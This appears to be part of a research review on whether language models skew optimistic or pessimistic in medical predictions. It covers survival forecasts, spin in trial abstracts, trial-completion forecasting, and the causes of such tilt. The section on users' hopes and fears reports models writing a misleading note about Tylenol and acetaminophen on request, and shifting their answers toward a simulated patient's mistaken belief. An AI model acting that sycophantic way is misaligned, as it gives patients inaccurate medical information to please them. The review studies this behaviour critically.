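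If GPT-5.6-Sol's only error were making predictions too close to the middle, it should have overestimated survival for pancreatic cancer, because most patients die early. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues report that it underestimated survival at longer horizons for nearly all the cancers, which suggests another cause as well. However, they do not name the exceptions, which could include pancreatic cancer.

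Outdated survival figures could be that cause. Gögl and Yau note that language models typically recall published statistics instead of learning from individual patients' data. A published ten-year survival rate describes people who began treatment at least ten years earlier, so it can be too low for patients who receive newer drugs. The Tokuhashi score predates the widespread use of many modern cancer drugs, and it was too pessimistic about survival beyond a year when either ChatGPT or the surgeons used it. This explanation is weaker for Providence, whose records include patients treated as early as 2000.

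The choice of patients may also matter. Providence's data covered only people who had started a systemic treatment such as chemotherapy, so they excluded those too frail to receive it. If GPT-5.6-Sol relied on published survival rates for everyone with the same cancer, its estimates would be too low for this healthier group, even if those rates were up to date.

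## Judging whether a treatment works

Doctors and patients also ask language models whether a treatment works. To answer, a model has to interpret the results of finished trials correctly or forecast the results of unfinished ones. Favourably worded reports made models from 2023 and 2024 overrate treatments, though newer models rarely mistake a failed trial for a successful one. In an October 2026 forecasting test, the models were on average pessimistic about whether trials would run to completion, but the test did not cover whether the treatments would help anyone.

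### How an accurate abstract can mislead

A clinical trial usually has a primary outcome, which the researchers choose in advance as the main test of the treatment, and several secondary ones. Suppose that 400 people with heart failure take either a new drug or a placebo for a year, with 200 in each group. The primary outcome is whether they go into hospital. The abstract, the short summary at the start of the research paper, ends like this:

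> Over one year, 31% of patients on the drug and 33% of patients on placebo went into hospital (p = 0.67). Patients on the drug could walk 20 metres further in six minutes (p = 0.03). The drug improves exercise capacity and is a promising option for people with heart failure.

All the numbers may be correct, but the drug failed its main test. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap of at least two percentage points about two-thirds of the time. The walking result is weak evidence, because the more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely they are to find a significant difference by chance. With ten unrelated secondary outcomes, a useless drug has a 40% chance of showing a significant difference (p below 0.05) in at least one. A fair conclusion would first state that the drug did not reduce hospital admissions.

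Spin is wording in a study report that makes a treatment look more beneficial than its results show. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, which found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts, depending on the field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common kind was hopeful language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging".

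### Ratings with and without spin

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin affects language models as it affects people. They used 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier experiment with cancer doctors and researchers. None of the 30 trials had found a significant difference in a primary outcome. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and the other was a neutral rewrite of about the same length. Twenty-two models read each abstract separately and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

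Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points, while it had raised the human experts' ratings by 0.71 points. All 22 models were more affected than the experts.

When Yun and colleagues asked the models directly whether an abstract contained spin, they were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet when asked about the treatment, even the models that scored above 80% at detecting spin changed their ratings in response to it more than the experts did.

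The models also passed the spin on. Each model rewrote the abstracts in language a ten-year-old could follow, and three of them then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. They rated treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the model, when the summaries came from spun abstracts. These gaps are about as large as those for the original abstracts, so simplifying the text did not remove the spin. No patients read the summaries, and they might react less strongly than the three models, which were more sensitive to spin than the experts.

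### What the rating gap measures

The gap between two ratings, like Skew (the OptimismBench score), is limited because it doesn't depend on the right answer. GPT-4o Mini rated one cancer screening method 7 when the abstract contained spin and 3 when it didn't. If the fair rating is 3, spin made the model too optimistic by four points, but if the fair rating is 5, the model was too optimistic about one version and too pessimistic about the other. The gap therefore measures how much wording can change a model's ratings, not whether the model has a bias of its own. But spin in published research nearly always favours the treatment, so a model that is easily influenced by wording will tend to overrate treatments in practice.

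The two abstracts in a pair can also contain different facts. In a breast cancer example, the neutral version reports that 35.4% of patients on treatment A died, compared with 33.5% on comparator B, but the version with spin leaves this out. A reader could reasonably rate the treatment lower after seeing those figures. However, treatment A was about as good as comparator B, which was also an active treatment. The question was whether treatment A would benefit patients, not whether it was better than comparator B, so a fairly high rating may be right. These problems make the size of the gap hard to interpret, but they don't explain why it was nearly five times as large for the models as for the experts.

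### Reducing the effect of spin

Yun and colleagues tried three ways to make the models less sensitive to spin. They also repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The table shows how much spin raised the average rating of a treatment's benefit.

| What the model received | Cancer abstracts | Other specialties |
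|---|---|---|
| The abstract alone | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| The abstract and its own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The abstract and the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| An instruction to check for spin first, then rate | 1.14 | Not given |
| Human experts, the abstract alone | 0.71 | Not tested |

Checking for spin first worked best for the cancer abstracts, but the models were still more affected by spin than the experts. In the other specialties it helped less, and a model's own earlier verdict on spin did not help at all, probably because the models were right about spin only 60% of the time. The smaller gaps in the second column may mean only that GPT-4o removed less of the spin than the human editors had.

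A smaller gap between ratings of spun and neutral abstracts does not always mean the ratings are more accurate. When GPT-4o Mini checked for spin first, its rating of the screening method fell from 7 to 4 for the spun abstract, but also from 3 to 2 for the neutral one. A model that rated every treatment 2 would have no gap, but it couldn't identify the treatments that work.

### Newer models and failed trials

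All 22 models in that experiment are now old. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the titles and abstracts of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its primary outcome. Of these trials, 146 (58%) had met it and 104 had not.

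The models correctly judged whether a trial had succeeded 96% to 97% of the time. They called 2% to 4% of the failed trials successful and 3% to 4% of the successful trials failures. These error rates were similar, with no sign of optimism. Windisch and colleagues also reversed the reported result in each abstract, and the models' answers matched the altered text in 96% to 99% of cases.

The researchers then removed most of the information given to the models. In one test, the models received only the paper's title, which sometimes reveals the result. In another, they received only the DOI, a code that identifies the paper and often the journal. The table, calculated from the published error rates, shows the share of trials that each model classified as successful.

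| Information given | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 58% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Title only | 55% | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| DOI only | 63% | 43% | 52% | 58% |

When the models were given only a DOI and had to guess, GPT-5.2 was slightly optimistic and Gemini 3 Flash was clearly pessimistic. If all three models had a strong tendency to predict that treatments work, it should have appeared here, where they had almost nothing else to go on.

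These results are encouraging, but Windisch and colleagues did not choose abstracts for their spin, and they asked a narrower question than the one in the spin experiment. A model could correctly identify that the heart failure drug missed its primary outcome and still rate its benefit 7 out of 10 because of the walking result.

Models make more mistakes when given only an abstract's conclusions. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on the same 250 trials. From the conclusions alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo classified about 158 trials as successful and o1 about 151, when 146 actually were. GPT-4o undercounted, at about 140.

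Koechli and colleagues examined ten failed trials that o1 judged successful from the conclusions but classified correctly from the full abstract. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome, one described an improvement in only some of the patients, and another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them. The remaining two clearly stated which treatment had done better, but it was the established one, and o1 had apparently mistaken it for the new treatment. This mistake is optimistic, but two cases are too few to show a tendency.

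Even a full abstract can mislead if the researchers have changed the primary outcome since registering the trial. For example, they might plan to measure both pain and knee movement, then report only pain. Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether small, older open models could spot such differences in 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes. The best combination of three models classified about 90% of the pairs correctly, but answering "different" every time would have scored 79%. About a quarter of the pairs it called a match were different, and each of those errors could hide a switched outcome.

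### Applying a result to the wrong patients

A summary can state a trial's result correctly but apply it to people the trial didn't study. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks in a trial of men under 60, and a model writes that "the drug prevents heart attacks". The model has overgeneralised the result to women and older men, even though it hasn't exaggerated the benefit for the men in the trial. Ajdovec and colleagues include such unjustified extrapolation in their definition of spin, but it is a different error from overstating the benefit, and fixing an overstated benefit won't fix it.

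Overgeneralising can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. If the drug is less effective or more dangerous for an 85-year-old woman, the summary is too optimistic for her. If her risk of a heart attack is much higher than the men's, she may gain more from the drug than they did. When a drug fails in people with advanced cancer and a model writes that "the drug does not work", that may be too pessimistic for people at an early stage. To find out whether these errors lean towards optimism or pessimism, researchers would have to count overgeneralised benefits, harms and failures separately.

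Models can make the same mistake when they use one trial to predict another. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, predicting the outcome of a trial called MIRACLE. The model found a similar completed trial, MARVEL, but did not take into account that MIRACLE was enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded.

### Forecasting whether cancer trials will finish

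*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested four recent models on 675 Phase 3 cancer trials that began after 2015. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that usually come before a drug's approval. The models received details such as the disease, treatments, outcomes and rules for who could take part, but not the trial's name. They estimated the probability that each trial would finish instead of stopping early.

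About 75% of the trials were completed, but the models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%. The next table splits each model's expected calibration error, in percentage points, into pessimistic and optimistic parts, using the method from the section on predicted deaths.

| Model | Average forecast | Signed error | ECE | Pessimistic part | Optimistic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | −10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
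| GPT-5.5 | 71% | −4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69% | −6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67% | −8 | 22 | 15 | 7 |

Completion is the better outcome here, so a negative error is pessimistic. Claude's error was almost entirely pessimistic. DeepSeek was also very overconfident, predicting exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have got by giving every trial a 75% chance of completion.

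Part of the apparent pessimism may come from a mismatch between the question and the trials. Fezzi asked for the probability that a trial would be completed "rather than terminated or withdrawn". A withdrawn trial is one that stops before it enrols anyone. But the test included only trials with published results, and none of those had been withdrawn. A model that allowed for withdrawals would have given forecasts that were too low for these trials, even if they were right for cancer trials in general.

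### Why completion is not success

A trial can run to completion and show that a drug is useless, or stop early because the drug works so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the other patients. Most trials that stop early do so for reasons unrelated to how well the treatment works. Fezzi classified the recorded reasons why 434 trials stopped. These trials came from the wider collection that included the test set.

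| Recorded reason for stopping | Share of stopped trials |
|---|---|
| Too few patients joined | 28% |
| Business, funding or administration | 17% |
| Effectiveness, or little prospect of showing a benefit | 16% |
| Safety | 8% |
| Other or unclear | 21% |
| None recorded | 10% |

A low forecast could therefore reflect a risk that the sponsor would run out of money rather than a low chance that the drug would work. Fezzi also scored the forecasts using only the completed trials and those that had stopped for reasons of effectiveness. Of these 541 trials, 94% were completed, but the average forecast was at most 82% to 89%, depending on the model, so the forecasts were still pessimistic. Even this stricter test counts a completed trial of an ineffective drug as a good outcome.

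### Clues and memories in old trials

Tests on past trials can make models look better at forecasting than they are. One reason is that the trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, replaces the number of patients researchers planned to enrol with the number who actually enrolled once a trial ends. The typical stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned number, compared with 102% for the typical completed trial.

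A forecaster who sees the final enrolment therefore has a clue about the outcome. Dividing actual by planned enrolment was enough to rank the trials with an AUC of 0.755, while planned enrolment alone was no better than chance. A conventional statistical model that Fezzi trained for comparison relied heavily on this clue, and its AUC fell from 0.716 to 0.556 without the enrolment figure. The language models' AUCs fell much less, by between 0.024 and 0.051.

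The language models also had the advantage of having memorized many of the trials. When given only a trial's design, with its name and enrolment removed, they produced the exact eight-digit registry number 43% to 69% of the time. Nobody could guess that number from the design. The models ranked the trials nearly as well from the registry number and title alone as from the full design, so the details of the design added little.

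The models' recall of past trials also erred toward pessimism. Of the trials recalled as having stopped early, 30% had actually been completed for Claude and 53% for DeepSeek. These errors may help explain the low average forecasts. If so, the pessimism comes from faulty recall of old trials and may not carry over to new ones.

To reduce the role of memory, Fezzi tested the models on 136 other trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped after 1 December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data end. Claude's training data run to June 2026, so a second comparison used only the 43 trials that ended from July onwards. The table shows the AUCs without enrolment figures.

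| Model | Original 675 trials | Ended from December 2025 | Ended from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

All four models were worse at ranking the newer trials. For the December group, only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than chance. The July group included only nine stopped trials, so its results are very uncertain, although Claude still did better than chance.

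Memory probably doesn't explain Claude's lead over GPT-5.5. If it did, the lead should have been largest for trials that ended between December and June, which only Claude could have seen in training. Instead, it was 0.01 for those trials and 0.24 for later trials, which neither model could have seen. The drop from the original trials is harder to explain, because the newer trials may also have been harder to predict.

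Fezzi reports how well the models ranked the newer trials, but not the models' average forecasts for them. The audit therefore can't show whether the forecasts are still pessimistic when the models can't have memorized the outcome.

### Forecasting whether the treatment will win

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing optimism about treatments. They asked models whether a treatment would do significantly better than the alternative, or whether a trial would meet a particular outcome. They used only trials with no public results before a set date, and had software search the web for earlier reports. Researchers checked 50 of the trials by hand and found a possible leak in one, a blurry photograph of a conference poster.

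The results are in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model predicted correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The last column shows the best of several conventional statistical models trained on older trials.

| Question and set of trials | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the treatment do better? Winter 2025 | 68% | 71% | 69% | 64% |
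| Will the treatment do better? Summer 2025 | 72% | 74% | 74% | 73% |
| Will the trial meet the outcome? Winter 2025 | 70% | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Will the trial meet the outcome? Summer 2025 | 59% | 58% | 58% | 68% |

The language models had some skill, but usually not much more than the conventional models. Wang and colleagues warn that Claude could have seen some of the Winter results in training and suggest that this helped it. But GPT-5's score on the second question fell almost as much between Winter and Summer, so the Summer trials may simply have been harder.

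Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model is optimistic. A model that correctly predicts 90% of the successes and 50% of the failures scores 70%, even though it predicts success too often. Swapping the two rates gives the same score to a model that predicts success too rarely.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would select 200 to 500 completed trials, give models only the information available when each trial began, and ask for the probability of success. The paper predicts that the models will be too optimistic because journals publish more successes than failures. A main measure would be the models' forecasts for trials that failed.

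That measure would make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look optimistic. If 40% of trials succeed and a model gives each one a 40% chance, its forecasts are right on average, but its forecast for every failed trial is 40 points above zero. Averaging the signed error across all the trials would avoid this problem. Testing models on completed trials would also let them rely on memory, as they did in Fezzi's audit. It would be better to use the trials collected by Wang and colleagues, who already asked the models for probabilities in some of their tests.

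### Why the size of a benefit is harder to predict

A model that predicts too many deaths can still be overoptimistic about a treatment. The benefit of a treatment is the difference between outcomes with it and without it. If a drug cut the death rate from 20% to 15%, for example, its benefit would be 5 percentage points. A model has to predict both rates, and its errors can cancel out or add up when one rate is subtracted from the other.

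| | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Model A | 21% | 11% | 10 points |
| Model B | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model C | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Model A's predicted death rates are both within four points of the truth, but its estimate of the drug's benefit is twice the true figure. Model B overestimates deaths in both groups and also doubles the benefit. Model C overestimates deaths as much as Model B does without the drug, and more than Model B does with it, yet its estimate of the benefit is exactly right. The pessimism that earlier studies found in predictions of death therefore doesn't show how the same models would estimate a treatment's benefit.

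Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models simulate how 59,508 people in 62 countries would respond to messages about climate change. The language models' average error in predicting people's answers was only 7% larger than that of simple statistical models. But their error in estimating how much the messages changed those answers was about twice as large as the statistical models' error. Researchers who checked only how realistic the individual answers were would have missed this problem.

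## Why a model's predictions tilt

The previous sections described errors in both directions. Models predicted too many deaths in several hospital studies and were too optimistic about patients with spinal cord compression. Researchers have looked for the causes in the text a model learns from, the later training that turns it into an assistant, the hopes of the person using it, and the wording of the question. Most of their evidence comes from invented scenarios and exam questions, which can show that a factor influences a model's answers, but seldom that the factor explains a particular error about real patients.

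### Too few failures in print

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that a model trained on published papers may learn that treatments usually work, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 trials succeed, and that researchers publish every success but only a third of the failures. The literature would then contain 40 successes and 20 failures, and a model that treated it as a fair sample would put the chance of success at 67% instead of 40%.

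The paper cites strong evidence that the literature is skewed toward positive results. Fanelli analysed more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007 and found that the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999, peaking at 88.6% in 2005. Franco and colleagues found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of publicly funded experiments. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the result. Published successes can also be unreliable. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 papers on using machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and found that 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, but 79% of those claims rested on weak comparisons.

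None of these figures is for clinical trials, where published failures can be common. Of the 250 cancer trials that Windisch and colleagues used, 42% had missed their primary outcome. A model's training text also includes plain statements about failure, such as the estimate that more than 90% of drugs entering clinical trials are never approved. If publication bias made models optimistic, most of them should be optimistic, because they learn from much the same literature. But when Windisch and colleagues gave models only a trial's identifying code, GPT-5.2 called slightly too many trials successful and Gemini 3 Flash called far too few.

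The link between skewed literature and skewed predictions is a hypothesis that, as the paper's author acknowledges, has not been tested empirically. The closest evidence the author cites is a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions of other reactions. The study shows that failures are informative, but not that leaving them out makes a model's medical predictions too optimistic.

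Besides its main proposal, a forecasting test on completed trials, the paper proposes comparing medical fields. If publication bias is the cause, models should overestimate success most in the fields where the published success rate is furthest above the real one. This would be a good test because a general habit of encouraging people would not obviously produce the same pattern. The data needed are scarce, and Fezzi knew of no study of trial outcomes that had reported a Brier score or a calibration curve.

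### Base models and chat models

A language model is first trained on a vast collection of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns this into a chat model that answers questions, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers its developers want. Cho and Koshiyama compared the two versions of 11 open models on the 60 OptimismBench scenarios. The last column of the table shows how often the base model gave a usable answer.

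| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Usable base answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 58% to 63% |
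| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 58% to 63% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | At least 99% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 11% |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The models in each pair share the same design and pretraining, so this is good evidence that post-training changes how a model answers these questions, and that the change depends on the developer's methods. Cho and Koshiyama go further and conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias.

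That conclusion depends on reading Skew as optimism, but Skew measures only how far a model's answers about success and failure are from adding up to 100. Llama-3.1-8B's two answers added up to about 102 before post-training and 122 afterwards. If only its answers about success rose, its balanced estimate became ten points more optimistic. If only its answers about failure rose, the estimate became ten points more pessimistic, and if both rose equally, the estimate did not change. The Skew scores are the same in all three cases. In six of the 11 pairs, the chat model's answers were further from adding up to 100 than the base model's, so post-training did not reliably make the answers more consistent.

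The missing answers weaken some of the comparisons. Mistral's base model produced only about 130 usable answers out of 1,200, roughly one per question. Cho and Koshiyama report that the gaps in the Llama data were unrelated to whether a question was about success or failure, but the missing answers could still have differed from the rest in other ways. Without the three pairs with many missing answers, five Qwen pairs and two Llama pairs remain, and the two groups still moved in opposite directions.

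Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis to be tested, that the split between Qwen and Llama comes from their developers' goals. Qwen's post-training put more weight on truthfulness, while Llama's put more on helpfulness, which other researchers have linked to overconfidence. Even if the link to overconfidence were confirmed, it would not explain the direction of the error.

There is less evidence from real patients, but it is easier to interpret. The extra training that produced MedJev made its predictions of hospital deaths less pessimistic, so later training can change a model's tilt. But Lee and colleagues trained MedJev on medical material for this kind of task, so their result doesn't show how ordinary post-training affects the tilt.

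### When the user has a hope or a fear

Developers often train chat models on human ratings, which reward the answers people prefer. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes how this can encourage sycophancy. A sycophantic model would give hopeful predictions to a hopeful patient.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would follow a medical request that made no sense, using 50 drugs that each have a brand name and a generic name. In one example, the user reports new side effects of Tylenol and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen, which is the same drug, instead (Mass General Brigham, *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*). The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading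 text in all 50 cases, and Llama3-8B did so in 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but in only 21 cases.

The models did much better when the researchers told them that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then turned down 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained why. After further training on 300 illogical requests, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 such requests about cancer drugs it had not been trained on, up from 12 before. It also turned down 5 of 20 reasonable requests, a drawback that Chen and colleagues play down.

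These models are old, and the task was writing rather than prediction. A model might write a false note on request and still give an accurate estimate of a patient's risk.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) came closer to a real consultation in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. They turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers and stressed whatever seemed to support it, without hiding the other facts. After three rounds, the tested model chose one of four answers.

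| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, patient with a wrong belief | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 points |

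The weaker models were badly misled, while o1-mini, the only one designed to reason at length before answering, barely changed. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 2.5. All seven models are now out of date, and current models may be less easily misled.

For every model except o1-mini, between 47% and 81% of errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers. That baseline is probably too low, because they had the patient believe the most plausible wrong answer, which a model might well have picked anyway. The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence of the belief's influence, but even that may overstate the problem in practice, since the simulated patient held firmly to the belief throughout and real patients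 are often less certain.

The study didn't separate hopeful beliefs from fearful ones, so it shows sycophancy rather than optimism. A patient who insists that a lump is a harmless cyst and one who insists that a headache is a brain tumour would push a sycophantic model in opposite directions. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A model may support the fear by listing unlikely ways the person could have been infected.

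Cho and Koshiyama found that their models gave nearly the same estimates for "a person", "you" and "your friend", but this doesn't contradict the experiments above. "You" meant the model, and "your friend" meant the model's friend, so the user had nothing at stake. None of the versions expressed a hope or a belief about the outcome, so the test can't show what happens when a patient writes that she is sure the treatment will work.

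*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers gave eight models trial abstracts and asked about the treatment in hopeful or doubtful terms. In the longest hopeful version, the user asks how effective the treatment is, mentions a friend who did well on it, seeks reassurance that it is safe, and thanks the model for recommending it. In the doubtful version, the friend did badly and the user decides against the treatment. Another model then judged what each answer concluded from the trials.

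In these longer conversations, the hopeful and doubtful versions led to the same conclusion 70.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% when the researchers ran the hopeful version twice. For single questions, the figures were 72.4% and 75.4%. The models often gave conflicting answers even when the wording stayed the same, and did so somewhat more often when the user's attitude changed. These percentages measure how often the answers agreed, not whether the hopeful user got the more favourable one.

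A patient's fear can change a model's advice about real cases. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, using the records of 67 people with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. When the patient's account included anxiety about having treatment, Claude Opus 4.6 switched from recommending treatment to making no clear recommendation in ten cases, and never switched the other way. ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such pattern. However, Gemini withdrew a recommendation for treatment in seven cases when the account was in the patient's voice but expressed no emotion.

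Across both kinds of anxiety (about treatment and about leaving the aneurysm alone), 18 changes moved away from the specialists' decision and 10 moved towards it, a difference that could be due to chance. Not every change is a mistake, because a patient's dread of surgery is a legitimate reason to weigh the options differently, but it should not change the estimated probability that the aneurysm will burst. A direct test of sycophancy in prediction would ask a model for that probability with and without a hope or fear added to the same record, then compare its answers with what happened.

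### Added sentences and equivalent wordings

Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence of good or bad news to their scenarios. Good news raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the good-news and bad-news estimates was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These shifts are large, but the sentences contained relevant facts. In the exam scenario, the good news was that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. Any sensible forecaster would raise the estimate, but nobody can say by how much because the scenarios are invented. Another of their tests gives better evidence of a fault. The estimated probability of an outcome should never fall as the evidence for it grows stronger, but in English, the estimates of five models broke rules of this kind in 28% to 33% of comparisons.

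A model's predictions can tilt if the facts in the prompt are one-sided. A patient who mentions that she still runs every morning, but not that she has lost ten kilos, may get an estimate that is too hopeful even from a model that weighs each fact correctly.

Framing can also change a model's answer, even though it alters only the wording of a case and not the facts. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to answer as a range of imaginary clinicians. It recommended surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time when the case gave survival rates, and 12% of the time when it gave the equivalent death rates. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that the gap between the two framings was 34 percentage points in earlier research on human doctors, and that Gemini-1.0-Pro showed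 no framing effect in this case. Both models are long obsolete. In a follow-up, Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, found that a warning made a GPT model discuss such biases over 100 times more often but reduced its overall bias by only 6.9%.

Newer models show a milder version of the effect. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. The researchers described the same odds in two ways, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models answered yes, no or uncertain, and their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. In a smaller check with three models, answers differed 34% of the time between wordings, but only 7% when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

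The negative wording usually turned a "yes" into an "uncertain" or an "uncertain" into a "no". These two shifts made up 92% of all changes, while reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.6% of cases. Positive wording therefore made the advice more favourable, even though the models were given the exact probability. This fault is in the advice rather than the prediction, so a model that estimated two patients' chances perfectly could still give them different recommendations when their prognosis was the same.

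More information doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read extra details before deciding, but the gap between wordings was within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of information. The study excluded reasoning models because earlier research had found them largely unaffected by framing. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that framing can affect the advice reasoning models give, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their answers in about a third of cases. Their measure counts shifts to and from "uncertain", which are smaller changes than choosing the opposite option.

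### Which causes could explain too many predicted deaths?

Publication bias should make a model expect treatments to work and patients to live longer, so it is a poor explanation for why models predicted too many deaths in several hospital studies. Sycophancy towards patients is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers wrote the prompts and no patient expressed hopes or fears.

Ignorance of base rates is the best-supported explanation. Models can use a base rate when the prompt states one. Every model in Cho and Koshiyama's control test did so, and in Wang and Redelmeier's 2024 experiment GPT-4 showed no sign of neglecting base rates when it interpreted a positive screening test. But a patient's record doesn't usually include the death rate among similar patients. When Zhan and colleagues added examples to the prompt, even random ones, the share of patients predicted to die fell by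 half, but the examples also made the prompt much longer. A cleaner test would add only one sentence giving the death rate. Ignorance of base rates can't explain everything, though, as GPT-4's pessimism about neurological outcomes after cardiac arrest showed.

Hospital notes may also make patients seem sicker than they are, because doctors write at length about what is wrong and often briefly about what is normal. If one discouraging sentence can lower an estimate by 7 to 10 points, a discharge summary full of them might lower it much further. The study of five cancers suggests that this hypothesis is at most part of the explanation, because GPT-5.6-Sol read short descriptions instead of doctors' notes and was still too pessimistic about long-term survival. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing a model's estimates from patients' full notes with its estimates from a plain list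 of the same facts.

The medical literature might have a similar effect, though this too is untested. Case reports often describe unusually severe illness, and published death rates may come from specialist hospitals that treat the sickest patients. If models learn from these without allowing for the selection, the same literature could make their predictions too optimistic about a drug and too pessimistic about the patient taking it.

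Post-training could make models cautious if the people rating their answers penalise false reassurance more than false alarms. Researchers could test this by repeating Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of base and chat models on patients with known outcomes, which would let them measure the tilt itself instead of Skew.

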